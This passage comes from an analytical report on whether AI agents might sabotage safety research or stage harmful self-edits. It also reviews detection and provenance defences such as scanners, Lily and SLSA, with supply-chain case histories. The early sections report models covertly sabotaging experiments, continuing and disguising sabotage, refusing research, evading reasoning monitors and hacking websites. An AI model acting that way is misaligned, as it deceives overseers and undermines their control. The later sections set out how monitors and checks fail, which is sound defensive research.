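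Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people read some of them and judged all of those to be false alarms, mostly because the model had reasonably justified doing less than it could. The researchers could not completely rule out sabotage in these runs, though they thought it more likely that the models had misunderstood the scenario. The result is weakest for GPT-5, whose reasoning they could not read.

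Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the research, especially when it would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. Open refusal is almost the opposite of staging, because the developer learns of the objection. Overall, the refusal rate did not depend on whether the research would change the tested model or another one, which is some evidence against self-preservation as the main motive.

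UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers 297 scenarios and newer Claude models. AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, which AISI counts as an improvement. Fewer refusals make the models more useful for safety research, but if a model still objects, developers lose a visible sign of its disagreement.

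AISI then added a second test of whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. The researchers gave each model a history of reasoning and actions aimed at sabotage, which a different model had generated and which they cut off at various points. They recorded whether the tested model raised and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

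Mythos Preview was also much more likely to disguise what it was doing. When it continued the sabotage and the history included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology take this pattern as a sign of scheming. They are right that disguised sabotage is more worrying than open sabotage, but the model did not start the sabotage, so the result does not show that it had an aim of its own.

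The tests are too small to detect rare behaviour. If a model sabotaged one task in 10,000 and AISI ran each of the 297 scenarios once, AISI would have a 97% chance of seeing no sabotage. A rate that low could still matter at a company where agents do tens of thousands of tasks, particularly if the model chose which tasks to sabotage. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might act only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

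Models can also tell these scenarios from real work when asked. Souly and colleagues traced much of the problem to the subject matter. The models could hardly distinguish simulated ordinary coding tasks from genuine records of AISI staff using Claude Code, but a request to alter a future model's behaviour made them suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate the results, because real requests of that kind might arouse the same suspicion. Their argument holds only if the mix of tasks is similar in simulation and real use, and it becomes less convincing as models handle more of this work and learn what it normally looks like.

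Lynch and colleagues did find covert sabotage in a different simulation. The model worked on a fictional research project that it had objected to, after the project's leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. Ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs. Most of these models sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

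These figures are not a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With only 20 runs per model, a model with a true rate of 14% would still show no cases about one time in twenty. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test made little visible difference.

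Shenoy, Zang and colleagues wrote in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026) that current models "do not appear to sabotage on their own". That fairly describes AISI's results, but it is too general given what Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Some models will hide sabotage within one simulated task if they have a strong enough reason to object to the task. No public study has found a model pursuing a hidden aim over months of otherwise useful work. Even Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a real maintainer served a goal that AISI had set.

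### Whether a purpose lasts from one version to the next

In 2024, Jia Tan could remember the plan from 2021. A new copy of an agent may have no memory of earlier sessions, but it has the same weights, so it tends to react similarly to the same situation. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 separate runs, openly or covertly. It found its earlier objections by reading the project's messages.

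This suggests that a purpose could persist in written records even if the model has no memory. But the researchers had written those records. The experiment shows that a model can take up an objection attributed to it, which is easier than forming a plan and preserving it for later copies.

An agent that finds its predecessor's half-finished sabotage is in a similar position to the models in UK AISI's continuation tests, and UK AISI itself mentions that one model might inherit another's work. Mythos Preview's 7% continuation rate seems to make a long plan very unlikely. If five copies in a row each had to continue the sabotage, and each independently had a 7% chance of doing so, all five would continue it in fewer than two of every million attempts.

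But 7% is an average over many histories. The model may have a small chance of continuing any sabotage, or it may nearly always continue a few particular kinds. In the second case, five copies with the same history might all continue the sabotage. Repeating each test many times with the same history would distinguish between these possibilities.

Replacing the model may interrupt a plan more effectively than restarting the same model. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, although Opus 4.6 did, so a newer model will not necessarily cooperate with an older one. An agent that changes only its scaffold does not face this interruption, because its weights stay the same and its notes, prompts and tools pass to the next version.

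### Anthropic's estimates of the risk

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models might sabotage it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, also rated it "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate to "low". The ratings are verbal categories and the reports cover somewhat different risks, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

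Earlier reassurance came partly from the models' limitations. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, argued that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. The argument from unreliability weakens as models improve. Axios reported that by August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer measured gains in capability.

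The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including planting code backdoors for future misaligned models and undermining safety research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through the argument for a low rating. Anthropic thinks its models are poor at reasoning without leaving visible signs and at disguising their actions. It also thinks a widespread tendency to cause serious harm would have shown up by now, but it is less confident about a tendency that appears only in certain contexts.

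Anthropic also argues that a model would have to think about such a plan many times before it succeeded, and that monitoring would catch it at least once. Even if monitors have only a 1% chance of catching each episode of planning, independently of the others, 300 episodes give a 95% chance of catching the model. The argument is weakest in assuming independence, because a monitor that cannot recognise a particular kind of reasoning will miss all 300 episodes. Someone also has to act on the alarm.

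Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. He accepts that the risk from current models is probably low, but does not think ruling out eight listed scenarios rules out the rest.

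Another reason for caution is that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. However, the models broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a developer can do that Collin could not

A company that runs an agent controls far more than Collin did. It can record every command and draft, including the proposals it rejects. It can replay a suspicious decision with one fact changed, as AISI did with Mythos 5, which nobody could do with Jia Tan's decisions. It can also restore an earlier version of the scaffold or the weights, and give the same change to fresh copies that know nothing of the agent's earlier work. These strong advantages are the best reason to think that an agent would find a two-year deception harder than a person would.

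Records and old versions help only if the company uses them in time. The 141,006 cases were in Anthropic's records while nobody was looking for them. Restoring an old version is also less useful if the company does not know when the trouble began, or if other systems have already learned from the agent's output.

Fresh copies of an agent are also not independent reviewers. If the agent writes a harmful change because of something in its weights, a copy may approve it for the same reason. Anthropic's list includes the possibility that a model acts to help future misaligned models, so a company worried about this should not rely on a model to review itself. A model from another developer would share fewer weaknesses with the agent, although it may still share some if the two learned from similar data.

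Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it deployed Mythos Preview widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only in later, monitored use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before release cannot be the main safeguard and that developers should deploy in stages, monitor continuously and renew an agent's permissions regularly. These measures suit a self-modifying agent particularly well, because each accepted self-edit produces a version that the original tests never covered.

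Commercial pressure discourages slow review. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the core business plan in Anthropic's stock market filing is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Requiring a person to understand every self-edit would slow that loop. A company could still reserve careful human review for edits to tests, permissions and training data, and let automated checks handle most other edits.

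### Telling drift from staging

Suppose an operator finds that three accepted self-edits, made weeks apart, together switch off a security check. The agent may have planned this, or it may have made three separate changes that each improved its score. The diffs, test results and approvals could be identical in both cases.

This is hard to settle under Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Misalignment in this sense is a property of the computation inside the model and excludes honest mistakes, but the computation need not be observable. Mowshowitz adds Nate Soares's point that an AI could create a misaligned successor through mere carelessness, so even an honest mistake could have an unsafe result.

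In a study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors did little better than chance at detecting sabotage by a human expert. The expert carried out research projects both honestly and with deliberate sabotage, and the auditors judged the full records. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditors gave the sabotaged project the higher probability of sabotage only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

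Finding more flaws in files that few people read does not show that an agent is targeting those files. An attacker would prefer them, but accidental flaws also collect there. Suppose an honest agent proposes 100 flawed edits to well-read files and 100 to neglected ones, and reviewers catch 60% of the former and 10% of the latter. The accepted code will contain 40 flaws in well-read files and 90 in neglected ones, which looks like targeting. Operators have good reason to keep rejected proposals, because these would reveal that the agent proposed 100 of each. However, a strategic agent might also submit flawed edits to well-read files to hide its targeting.

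To judge intent, Lynch and colleagues consider what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treat written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what drove the behaviour. A mismatch between a model's actions and its answers, like the one Järviniemi and colleagues found, is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the model intended to deceive.

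Replaying the task under changed conditions is probably a more informative way to distinguish a staged change from an honest mistake. If a misleading test caused the flaw, correcting the test should reduce it, and telling the agent that an expert will read the file should have less effect. If the agent is staging a change, telling it to expect close review should have a large effect. The comparison is imperfect because an honest agent may also take more care when it expects a reader, and a strategic agent may recognise the replay.

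Even when a pattern looks suspicious, drift will usually be the more likely explanation. If only one harmful combination in 10,000 is deliberate, and the pattern is 100 times as likely under staging as under drift, the chance of staging is still only about 1%. The operator should remove the three edits either way. If the cause was drift, it may be enough to correct the test and look for other edits that the same test led to. If staging remains a serious possibility, every change from that model needs another review, including the useful ones, as the University of Minnesota's kernel commits did.

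## Detection: what exposed the known cases and how well scanning works

Somebody has to notice three suspicious self-edits before an operator can ask whether they were drift or staging. People noticed the attacks described so far in very different ways. FutureSearch (2026) recounts that in March 2026 a plugin for the code editor Cursor installed a malicious version of LiteLLM on one of the company's machines as an indirect dependency, and the malware crashed the machine. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the attackers uploaded the first malicious version.

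| Case | Where the harmful part lay | Time from release to discovery | Who found it | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | The published copy of a new dependency | Less than 11 weeks | Users of a development tool | A warning about an outdated function |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Orion's compiled files | More than eight months | FireEye | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Test files in the repository and a script in the release archive | 33 days | Freund | Slow logins and memory errors |
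| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Files uploaded straight to PyPI | 69 minutes | FutureSearch | A crashed machine |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A package built from the attacker's repository | About 80 minutes | The company has not said | The company has not said |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Files apparently uploaded straight to PyPI | Three minutes, by Endor Labs' account | Endor Labs' scanner | Malicious code in a new release |
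| Linux kernel patches, 2020 | Proposed patches | Flawed patches never merged | Kernel reviewers | Incorrect fixes |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | A pull request | Never merged | An outside developer and, separately, AISI's security staff | Suspicious code; traffic through Tor |

Six of these attacks reached users. Three of them were exposed when the software behaved oddly in use. The login alert that led FireEye to the SolarWinds backdoor was a planned check, but it protected employee accounts and was unrelated to Orion. The Agent Framework case is the only one in which the first known sign came from a check designed to find malicious releases. The two attacks that never got past the proposal stage failed after people read the code.

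Planned checks may have done better than the table suggests, partly because an attack that a scanner stops in minutes rarely becomes famous. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) also says the company's scanner blocked the March LiteLLM releases within seconds. That would have protected Sonatype's customers, but everyone else could still download the malware until PyPI quarantined it two and a half hours after the first upload.

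### Ways of looking for malicious code

A defender can compare a release with the repository it supposedly came from. The 2024 paper *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* describes tools that search for "phantom lines", which appear in a package but not in its source repository. Such a comparison would have worked well for LiteLLM in March, since FutureSearch found no matching release on GitHub. It might also have exposed event-stream's bad dependency, whose files on GitHub looked innocent, according to CNCF. For XZ Utils, it would have shown the malicious script among many harmless differences.

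Static scanning examines code without running it. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that malicious packages are hard to tell from harmless ones because both call the same functions. A package that starts another program, for example, may be a build tool or an attack. The malicious code may also be somewhere the scanner does not check. In 21% of the malicious packages studied, the only malicious code was a command in the installation settings, outside the JavaScript files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites the security company Kaspersky's view that traditional malware scanning struggled with XZ Utils because the attack worked through the build.

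Running a package in isolation shows only what it does under the conditions of the test. Event-stream's dependency would have passed, because its harmful code ran only inside Copay. Defenders can also isolate a build. *Build Code is Still Code* describes a tool called Foreman that does this. For XZ Utils, the researchers gave Foreman a rule that the compiling step may not read the directory of test files, and it warned about exactly the two files that hid the backdoor. The rule is sensible for almost any project, but the researchers wrote it already knowing where the backdoor was.

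Other tools look for unusual people or projects. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) scored XZ Utils after the attack and gave it the maximum risk for the number of essential packages that depended on it and for having no automated alerts about its own dependencies. Both could be true of many healthy projects. Przymus and Durieux concluded that signs such as unusually fast growth in a contributor's expertise often fit an enthusiastic newcomer equally well. Even the narrower task of spotting package names that imitate others produces many errors. *ConfuGuard* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 13%, a large improvement on earlier tools.

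Monitoring software in use has the best record in the table, but it usually works only after the malicious code has started running. It also depends on someone investigating a small anomaly, such as a half-second delay, that many administrators would have ignored.

### Catch rates and false alarms

Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table shows six of the detectors, with false alarm rates calculated from the published results.

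| Detector | Method | Malicious versions caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 86% |
| IntelGuard | Language model that consults reports on known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules written by people | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, decision tree | Statistical model trained on earlier malware | 65.6% | 0.07% |
| GENIE | Queries that trace data through the code | 46.1% | 0.1% |
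| SocketAI | Language model that judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the large gap in their results comes from how each tool uses the model. IntelGuard retrieves similar examples of known malware for comparison. SocketAI tells the model to challenge its own findings, which often led it to withdraw correct ones. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial service may do better.

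These rates can change quickly. SAP's decision tree caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, because attackers had switched to shorter, simpler code that looked more like an ordinary package. IntelGuard stayed above 91% for every period from 2021 onwards.

About 80% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection, so the benchmark mostly measures how well tools catch crude attacks. The tools would probably catch attacks as careful as Jia Tan's much less often.

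*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with different prompts and settings. Few combinations missed most of the malware, but in 51% of combinations more than half of the flags were false alarms. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect. This part of the study used only 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones, so missing one malicious file lowers a model's detection rate by ten percentage points.

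In a larger test on 370 malicious packages, the models had to name the specific signs of malice and found only 41% of them. They recognised 2% of the cases in which a package skipped certificate checks, the flaw that spread through the agents in Roesner and Kohno's experiments. The models had 47 kinds of sign to choose from and may have named more obvious ones instead. Still, an operator should not assume that a language model's explanation for flagging a change covers everything wrong with it.

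### When one change in 10,000 is malicious

Suppose that one change in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 changes, it will on average flag 0.95 malicious changes and 99.99 harmless ones. That makes about 101 flags, of which roughly one in 106 is right. In general, if a fraction *p* of changes is malicious, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

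*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When malicious changes are this rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate. Raising *c* from 95% to 100% would barely affect the result, while cutting *f* to 0.1% would make about one in 12 flags correct. Applying the formula to the npm detectors reverses their apparent ranking. IntelGuard has the best overall accuracy in the table, but only about one in 160 of its flags would be correct. About one in 11 flags from SAP's decision tree would be correct, although it misses a third of the malware.

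PyPI began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) reports that an earlier machine-learning screen flagged 539 of 2,288 npm package updates, almost a quarter.

Montaruli and colleagues therefore set their own detector to flag only about 0.1% of harmless packages. Over 37 days they ran it on 91,949 packages from PyPI, and each day it found on average 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms. A few volunteers could review fewer than five flags a day, and more than half of the flags were right. But about one package in 1,000 was malicious, because anyone can upload to PyPI. If malicious packages were ten times rarer, only about one flag in ten would be right. The daily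 figures also leave out any malware that the detector missed.

Nobody knows how many of an agent's self-edits are malicious. For many agents there may be none, and then every flag for malice is a false alarm. If an agent proposes 1,000 self-edits a day and the numbers in the first example apply, reviewers would get about ten flags a day, and a correct one about every ten or eleven days. Checking the flags at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours a day. A company could manage that if its reviewers did not learn to dismiss the flags. Some of the false alarms would still be useful, because they would point to honest mistakes that need fixing.

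A second check on the flagged changes would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same catch and false alarm rates, the two together would still catch 90% of malicious changes, and nearly half of the changes they both flagged would be malicious. But real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In the npm study, GuardDog and IntelGuard flagged about 29 of the same harmless packages. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three.

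### Comparing the behaviour of successive versions

A scanner that examines only one version of a program can check whether the program's behaviour is suspicious in general. Comparing that version with the previous one allows a more specific check for new behaviour. *Not In My Git Yard* presents Lily, a system that makes this comparison for each commit or release. Lily records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

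Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and notes which kinds of system call each input causes. Let P_new(*x*) be that set of calls for input *x*, and P_old(*x*) the set for the old version. Let R be the collection of inputs saved from testing earlier versions. Lily reports *x* as suspicious if

P_new(*x*) ≠ P_new(*r*) for every *r* in R, and P_new(*x*) ≠ P_old(*x*)

The first condition allows for legitimate new features, because Lily runs the saved inputs on the new version and treats whatever happens as normal. The second excludes odd behaviour that the old version already had. Lily then traces the suspicious calls back to the lines that changed. For a backdoor that attackers added to the file-transfer server vsFTPd in 2011, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven, few enough for even a tired reviewer to read properly.

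The researchers planted known backdoors in 13 open-source programs. Lily detected them in 90% of its runs on commits and 83% of its runs on releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. If one commit in 10,000 were malicious, about one flag in 23 would be correct, a much higher share than in the first example despite the lower detection rate.

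But Lily can check only code that runs during the test. In a separate measurement on 337 commits, fuzzing ran about 32% of the lines on average, so the 90% probably applies to backdoors in code that fuzzing can reach. The researchers also recommend that the platform hosting the code run Lily, since maintainers can often skip their own project's tests. A self-modifying agent should not be able to skip this check either.

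Language models can also compare versions. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each summarised the differences between a clean compiled copy of liblzma and the backdoored one, then judged whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 correctly called it malicious from either model's summary. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summary but called the change harmless from its own. Both models came out long after the XZ attack became famous, so they may have recognised it. The researchers had also chosen a pair of versions that included a backdoor.

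Comparing two versions of an agent is harder, because an agent can act differently each time it does the same task. An operator would need to run both versions many times on the same tasks and compare how often each one opens a network connection, edits a test or asks for a new permission. The operating system should record these actions rather than the agent's own code, since an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its code was supposed to log. If an action never happens in 300 independent runs, the operator can be about 95% confident that it happens in less than 1% of runs on similar tasks.

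The choice of old version also matters, because an agent that becomes slightly less careful with every self-edit could pass each comparison with its immediate predecessor. Comparing it with a fixed earlier version that people have examined closely would show the accumulated change. Lily has a related weakness, because its baseline for normal behaviour comes partly from inputs saved in earlier rounds, and an attacker could try to corrupt those inputs in advance. In the researchers' tests, a stricter mode prevented this by discarding inherited inputs on which the two versions differ, though it would probably raise more false alarms.

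### Hidden tests and delayed release

A self-modifying agent improves on whatever its selector measures, so the operator also needs tests that the agent cannot see or change. Hiding the test files may not be enough, because the answers can remain in a task's version history, as they did in the early Hyperagents runs.

Hidden tests also become less informative with repeated use. If the operator rejects every version that fails them, all later versions descend from ones that passed, so selection gradually favors passing the hidden tests themselves. The operator can slow this by regularly replacing some of the tests and keeping a few for rare audits whose results do not affect which version survives.

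Delaying a release gives people time to find problems before it reaches important systems. PyPI's suggested cooldown works partly because other people install new releases immediately. If every user waited three days, no user's machine would crash on the first day to reveal a problem, and detection would depend on scanners alone. A self-edit normally has no other users, so the operator has to create a trial in which the new version does low-risk work with few permissions while the old version handles everything else.

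Some problems, like the SolarWinds backdoor, will take longer to appear than any practical trial lasts, so an operator should be able to roll back much further than the length of the trial. Rolling back only the scaffold may not be enough, because the rejected version may have written memories or tools that the older version would then use. Automating the rollback also helps, because removing LiteLLM's Docker images in October depended on waking the people with access.

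### Conditions that nobody tests

More tests and longer trials cannot rule out behaviour that depends on a condition nobody has tried. The XZ backdoor ran commands only for someone with a particular private key, and Lily's developers cite this key check as an example of how a backdoor can stay inactive during fuzzing. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion random numbers every second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it.

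The condition does not have to be secret or deliberate. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, it was whether a task used security-related words. The calculation from 300 clean runs cannot rule out such a condition either, because it applies only to tasks drawn from the same mix as those runs. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, even a very large set of detectable tests reveals little about how it behaves in real use.

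By reading an agent's code and prompts, reviewers can find a condition for misbehavior that testing missed, but they can't read one that is stored in the weights. Limits on permissions still work in that case. An agent without access to the release key cannot sign a bad release, even if no one has tested the situation in which it would try.

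## SLSA: recording where software came from

A user can check where a release came from instead of searching it for malicious code. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 never passed through the project's build system, so a reliable record of origin would have exposed them even to someone who could not read the code. SLSA (pronounced "salsa") grades how much people can trust such records.

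Google proposed SLSA in 2021, basing it on checks it already applied to its own software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, now maintains it. The first version had a single series of levels covering source code, builds and provenance. OpenSSF's *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments* (2023) describes how version 1.0 split the levels into tracks to make adoption easier, beginning with builds. The current version, 1.2, adds a track for source code.

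### Build levels and source levels

A release can be at one level for its build and another for its source. The table combines the levels from SLSA's *Build* and *Source*.

| Level | What it requires | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong source |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
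| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects its signing keys | Tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | Version control | Confusion over which code a release contains |
| Source 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and records who changed what | Rewritten history and untraceable changes |
| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules | Changes that bypass those rules |
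| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | One insider or stolen account acting alone |

Build level 2 makes it hard for an outsider to forge a record, but code running inside the build may still corrupt the result. Level 3 addresses this by isolating builds. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a build must not be able to affect a later build's environment, plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, or access the platform's signing key.

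Source level 3 requires rules to be enforced continuously. If an administrator switches a rule off, any change accepted while it is off breaks that continuity, and the platform has to start the record again from a later revision. This would have mattered in October 2026, when an attacker switched off LiteLLM's review rule and pushed a change. Because the hosting platform issues the records, restoring the rule afterwards would not have hidden the gap. Users would have benefited only if their software had checked the source level before installing the release.

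The SLSA levels don't cover revisions made before a project adopted SLSA. If an agent's code already contains a backdoor when its operator adopts level 4, doing so won't remove the backdoor.

### Two-party review

Source level 4 requires a second trusted person to approve a trusted author's change. If the author is not trusted, two trusted reviewers must approve it. Reviewers must approve the final version, so the author cannot add something after the review. Approval for one branch does not carry over to another.

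SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover security, so an approval from someone who checked only the style would still meet the review requirement. Platforms must also show readable differences for text files, but this is only recommended for other files, such as the XZ test files.

The rule is also about people, but a platform checks accounts. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used two stolen tokens to start and approve the same release. At XZ Utils, Collin would have been the second reviewer, but an attacker could have bypassed him by gaining maintainer rights for another invented identity.

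### Reading a provenance attestation

When GitHub introduced provenance for npm, it published an attestation for sigstore-js, a JavaScript library. The main parts of such a record are as follows.

| Part | Content in this example | What a verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact digest | A hash, or short fingerprint, of the package file | The hash of the file the user downloaded |
| Source | The sigstore-js repository at commit 5b8c0801 | The repository the user expects |
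| Build instructions | The release workflow on the main branch | The workflow and branch the project uses for releases |
| Builder | GitHub's automated build service | The builders the user trusts |
| Signature | A signature tied to that build's identity | The signing service's public certificates |

The verifier first checks the signature, since the other fields can't be trusted if anyone could have written them. It then computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the hash in the record. Changing a single character of the file would give a different hash, so a match shows that the record describes this file. Finally, the verifier compares the source, instructions and builder with the expected values. If any comparison fails, it should reject the file.

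A verifier has to get the expected values from somewhere other than the attestation. An attacker can build a malicious package in their own public repository and get a valid attestation that accurately identifies that repository. A verifier that checks only whether a valid attestation exists will accept the package.

The commit identifies the code that a reviewer should read, though a user usually has no expected commit to compare it with.

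### Sigstore and trusted publishing

Signing traditionally requires the developer to keep a private key secret for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious files. Sigstore, a free signing service under OpenSSF, replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one. The build service gives each build an identity token that states its repository and workflow. Sigstore checks the token, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and enters the signature in a public log.

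Trusted publishing uses the same kind of token to authorise an upload, so the project no longer needs to store a publishing password. GitHub announced it for npm in July 2025 in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, npm automatically generates provenance for packages published this way, but only for public packages built from public repositories. PyPI, RubyGems and several other registries also support trusted publishing. GitHub notes that when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, researchers treat this as a sign that an attacker may have published with stolen credentials.

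Adoption is incomplete. In 2026, Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* examined 27 of the most downloaded npm packages and found that about half did not use trusted publishing. The sample is small and covers only unusually prominent packages. The figure may also describe provenance instead, because Commit dates trusted publishing on npm to 2023, when the registry had introduced provenance but not trusted publishing.

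OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* describes publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong personal login as the most secure option for many projects, partly because automated pipelines have more hidden parts. This protects a release from attacks on the pipeline, but leaves users with no independent record connecting the file to its source. A strong login would not have prevented the XZ attack, because Jia Tan, who made the malicious archives, was a maintainer.

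### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Provenance shows where an artifact came from, but not whether the source is benign or whether whoever started the build was authorized to do so.

On 11 May 2026, in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. All had valid attestations naming the correct repository, workflow and branch. A badly configured workflow had run code from an outsider's pull request with the project's own privileges. That code contaminated a cache that the release build later used, and the attackers took the build's identity token.

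npm's built-in provenance reaches only build level 2, so the SLSA project disputes several reports that these packages met level 3. It argues that a level 3 platform would have blocked the contaminated cache. The project has an interest in defending its levels, but the argument follows from its published requirements, and it admits that the workflow's original mistake was outside SLSA's scope. Checking the builder's identity would not have helped, because the malicious packages came from the expected builder. However, both builds that published malicious versions failed after a test caught a problem, so an alert for packages published by failed builds could have revealed the attack within minutes.

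Three weeks later, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 packages that Red Hat uses in a web console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes this to a compromised GitHub account. The attackers did not touch the main branch, which was protected. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), they used branches that existed for seconds, and npm accepted the releases because it checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. BoostSecurity inferred part of this from the attackers' success and called its findings preliminary.

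The attestations correctly recorded the temporary branches. Anyone who compared them with the branch Red Hat normally releases from could have rejected the packages immediately. The same comparison would have passed in TanStack's case because the branch was right.

A third case followed in September. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked the GHAPPIER campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

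### What provenance would have changed in the earlier cases

At SolarWinds, signed provenance alone would probably have made the backdoored files look more trustworthy, because it would have correctly identified the repository and build server. Level 3 would have made it harder for Sunspot to stay on the server between builds. But the levels' protections depend on nobody having taken over the platform itself, and intruders who had spent months in the company's network might have done that.

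Provenance would have helped more with XZ Utils. The script that activated the backdoor was not in the repository, so a hosted build from it could not have included the script unless Jia Tan had first committed it. Committing it would have put the script in a public diff, where someone might have discovered it. But Jia Tan had the authority to commit it, and a perfect provenance record would then have pointed to malicious source code.

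A strict provenance check would have rejected LiteLLM's March releases because the attackers uploaded them directly. The October release went through the official pipeline, so it could have had a valid build record. The useful evidence would have been the unreviewed change in the source record. Provenance would not have stopped event-stream's bad dependency if the attacker had built it from a repository containing the same malicious code. The new maintainer was entitled to add the dependency and publish the release.

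### The npm flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing had a flaw that let an outsider take over a package without stealing anything. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified the authorised repository by its name. GitHub lets other people reuse many names after the owner renames or deletes a repository, so a stranger could claim an abandoned name and gain the right to publish the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that this worked only if the repository had never published a version of the package.

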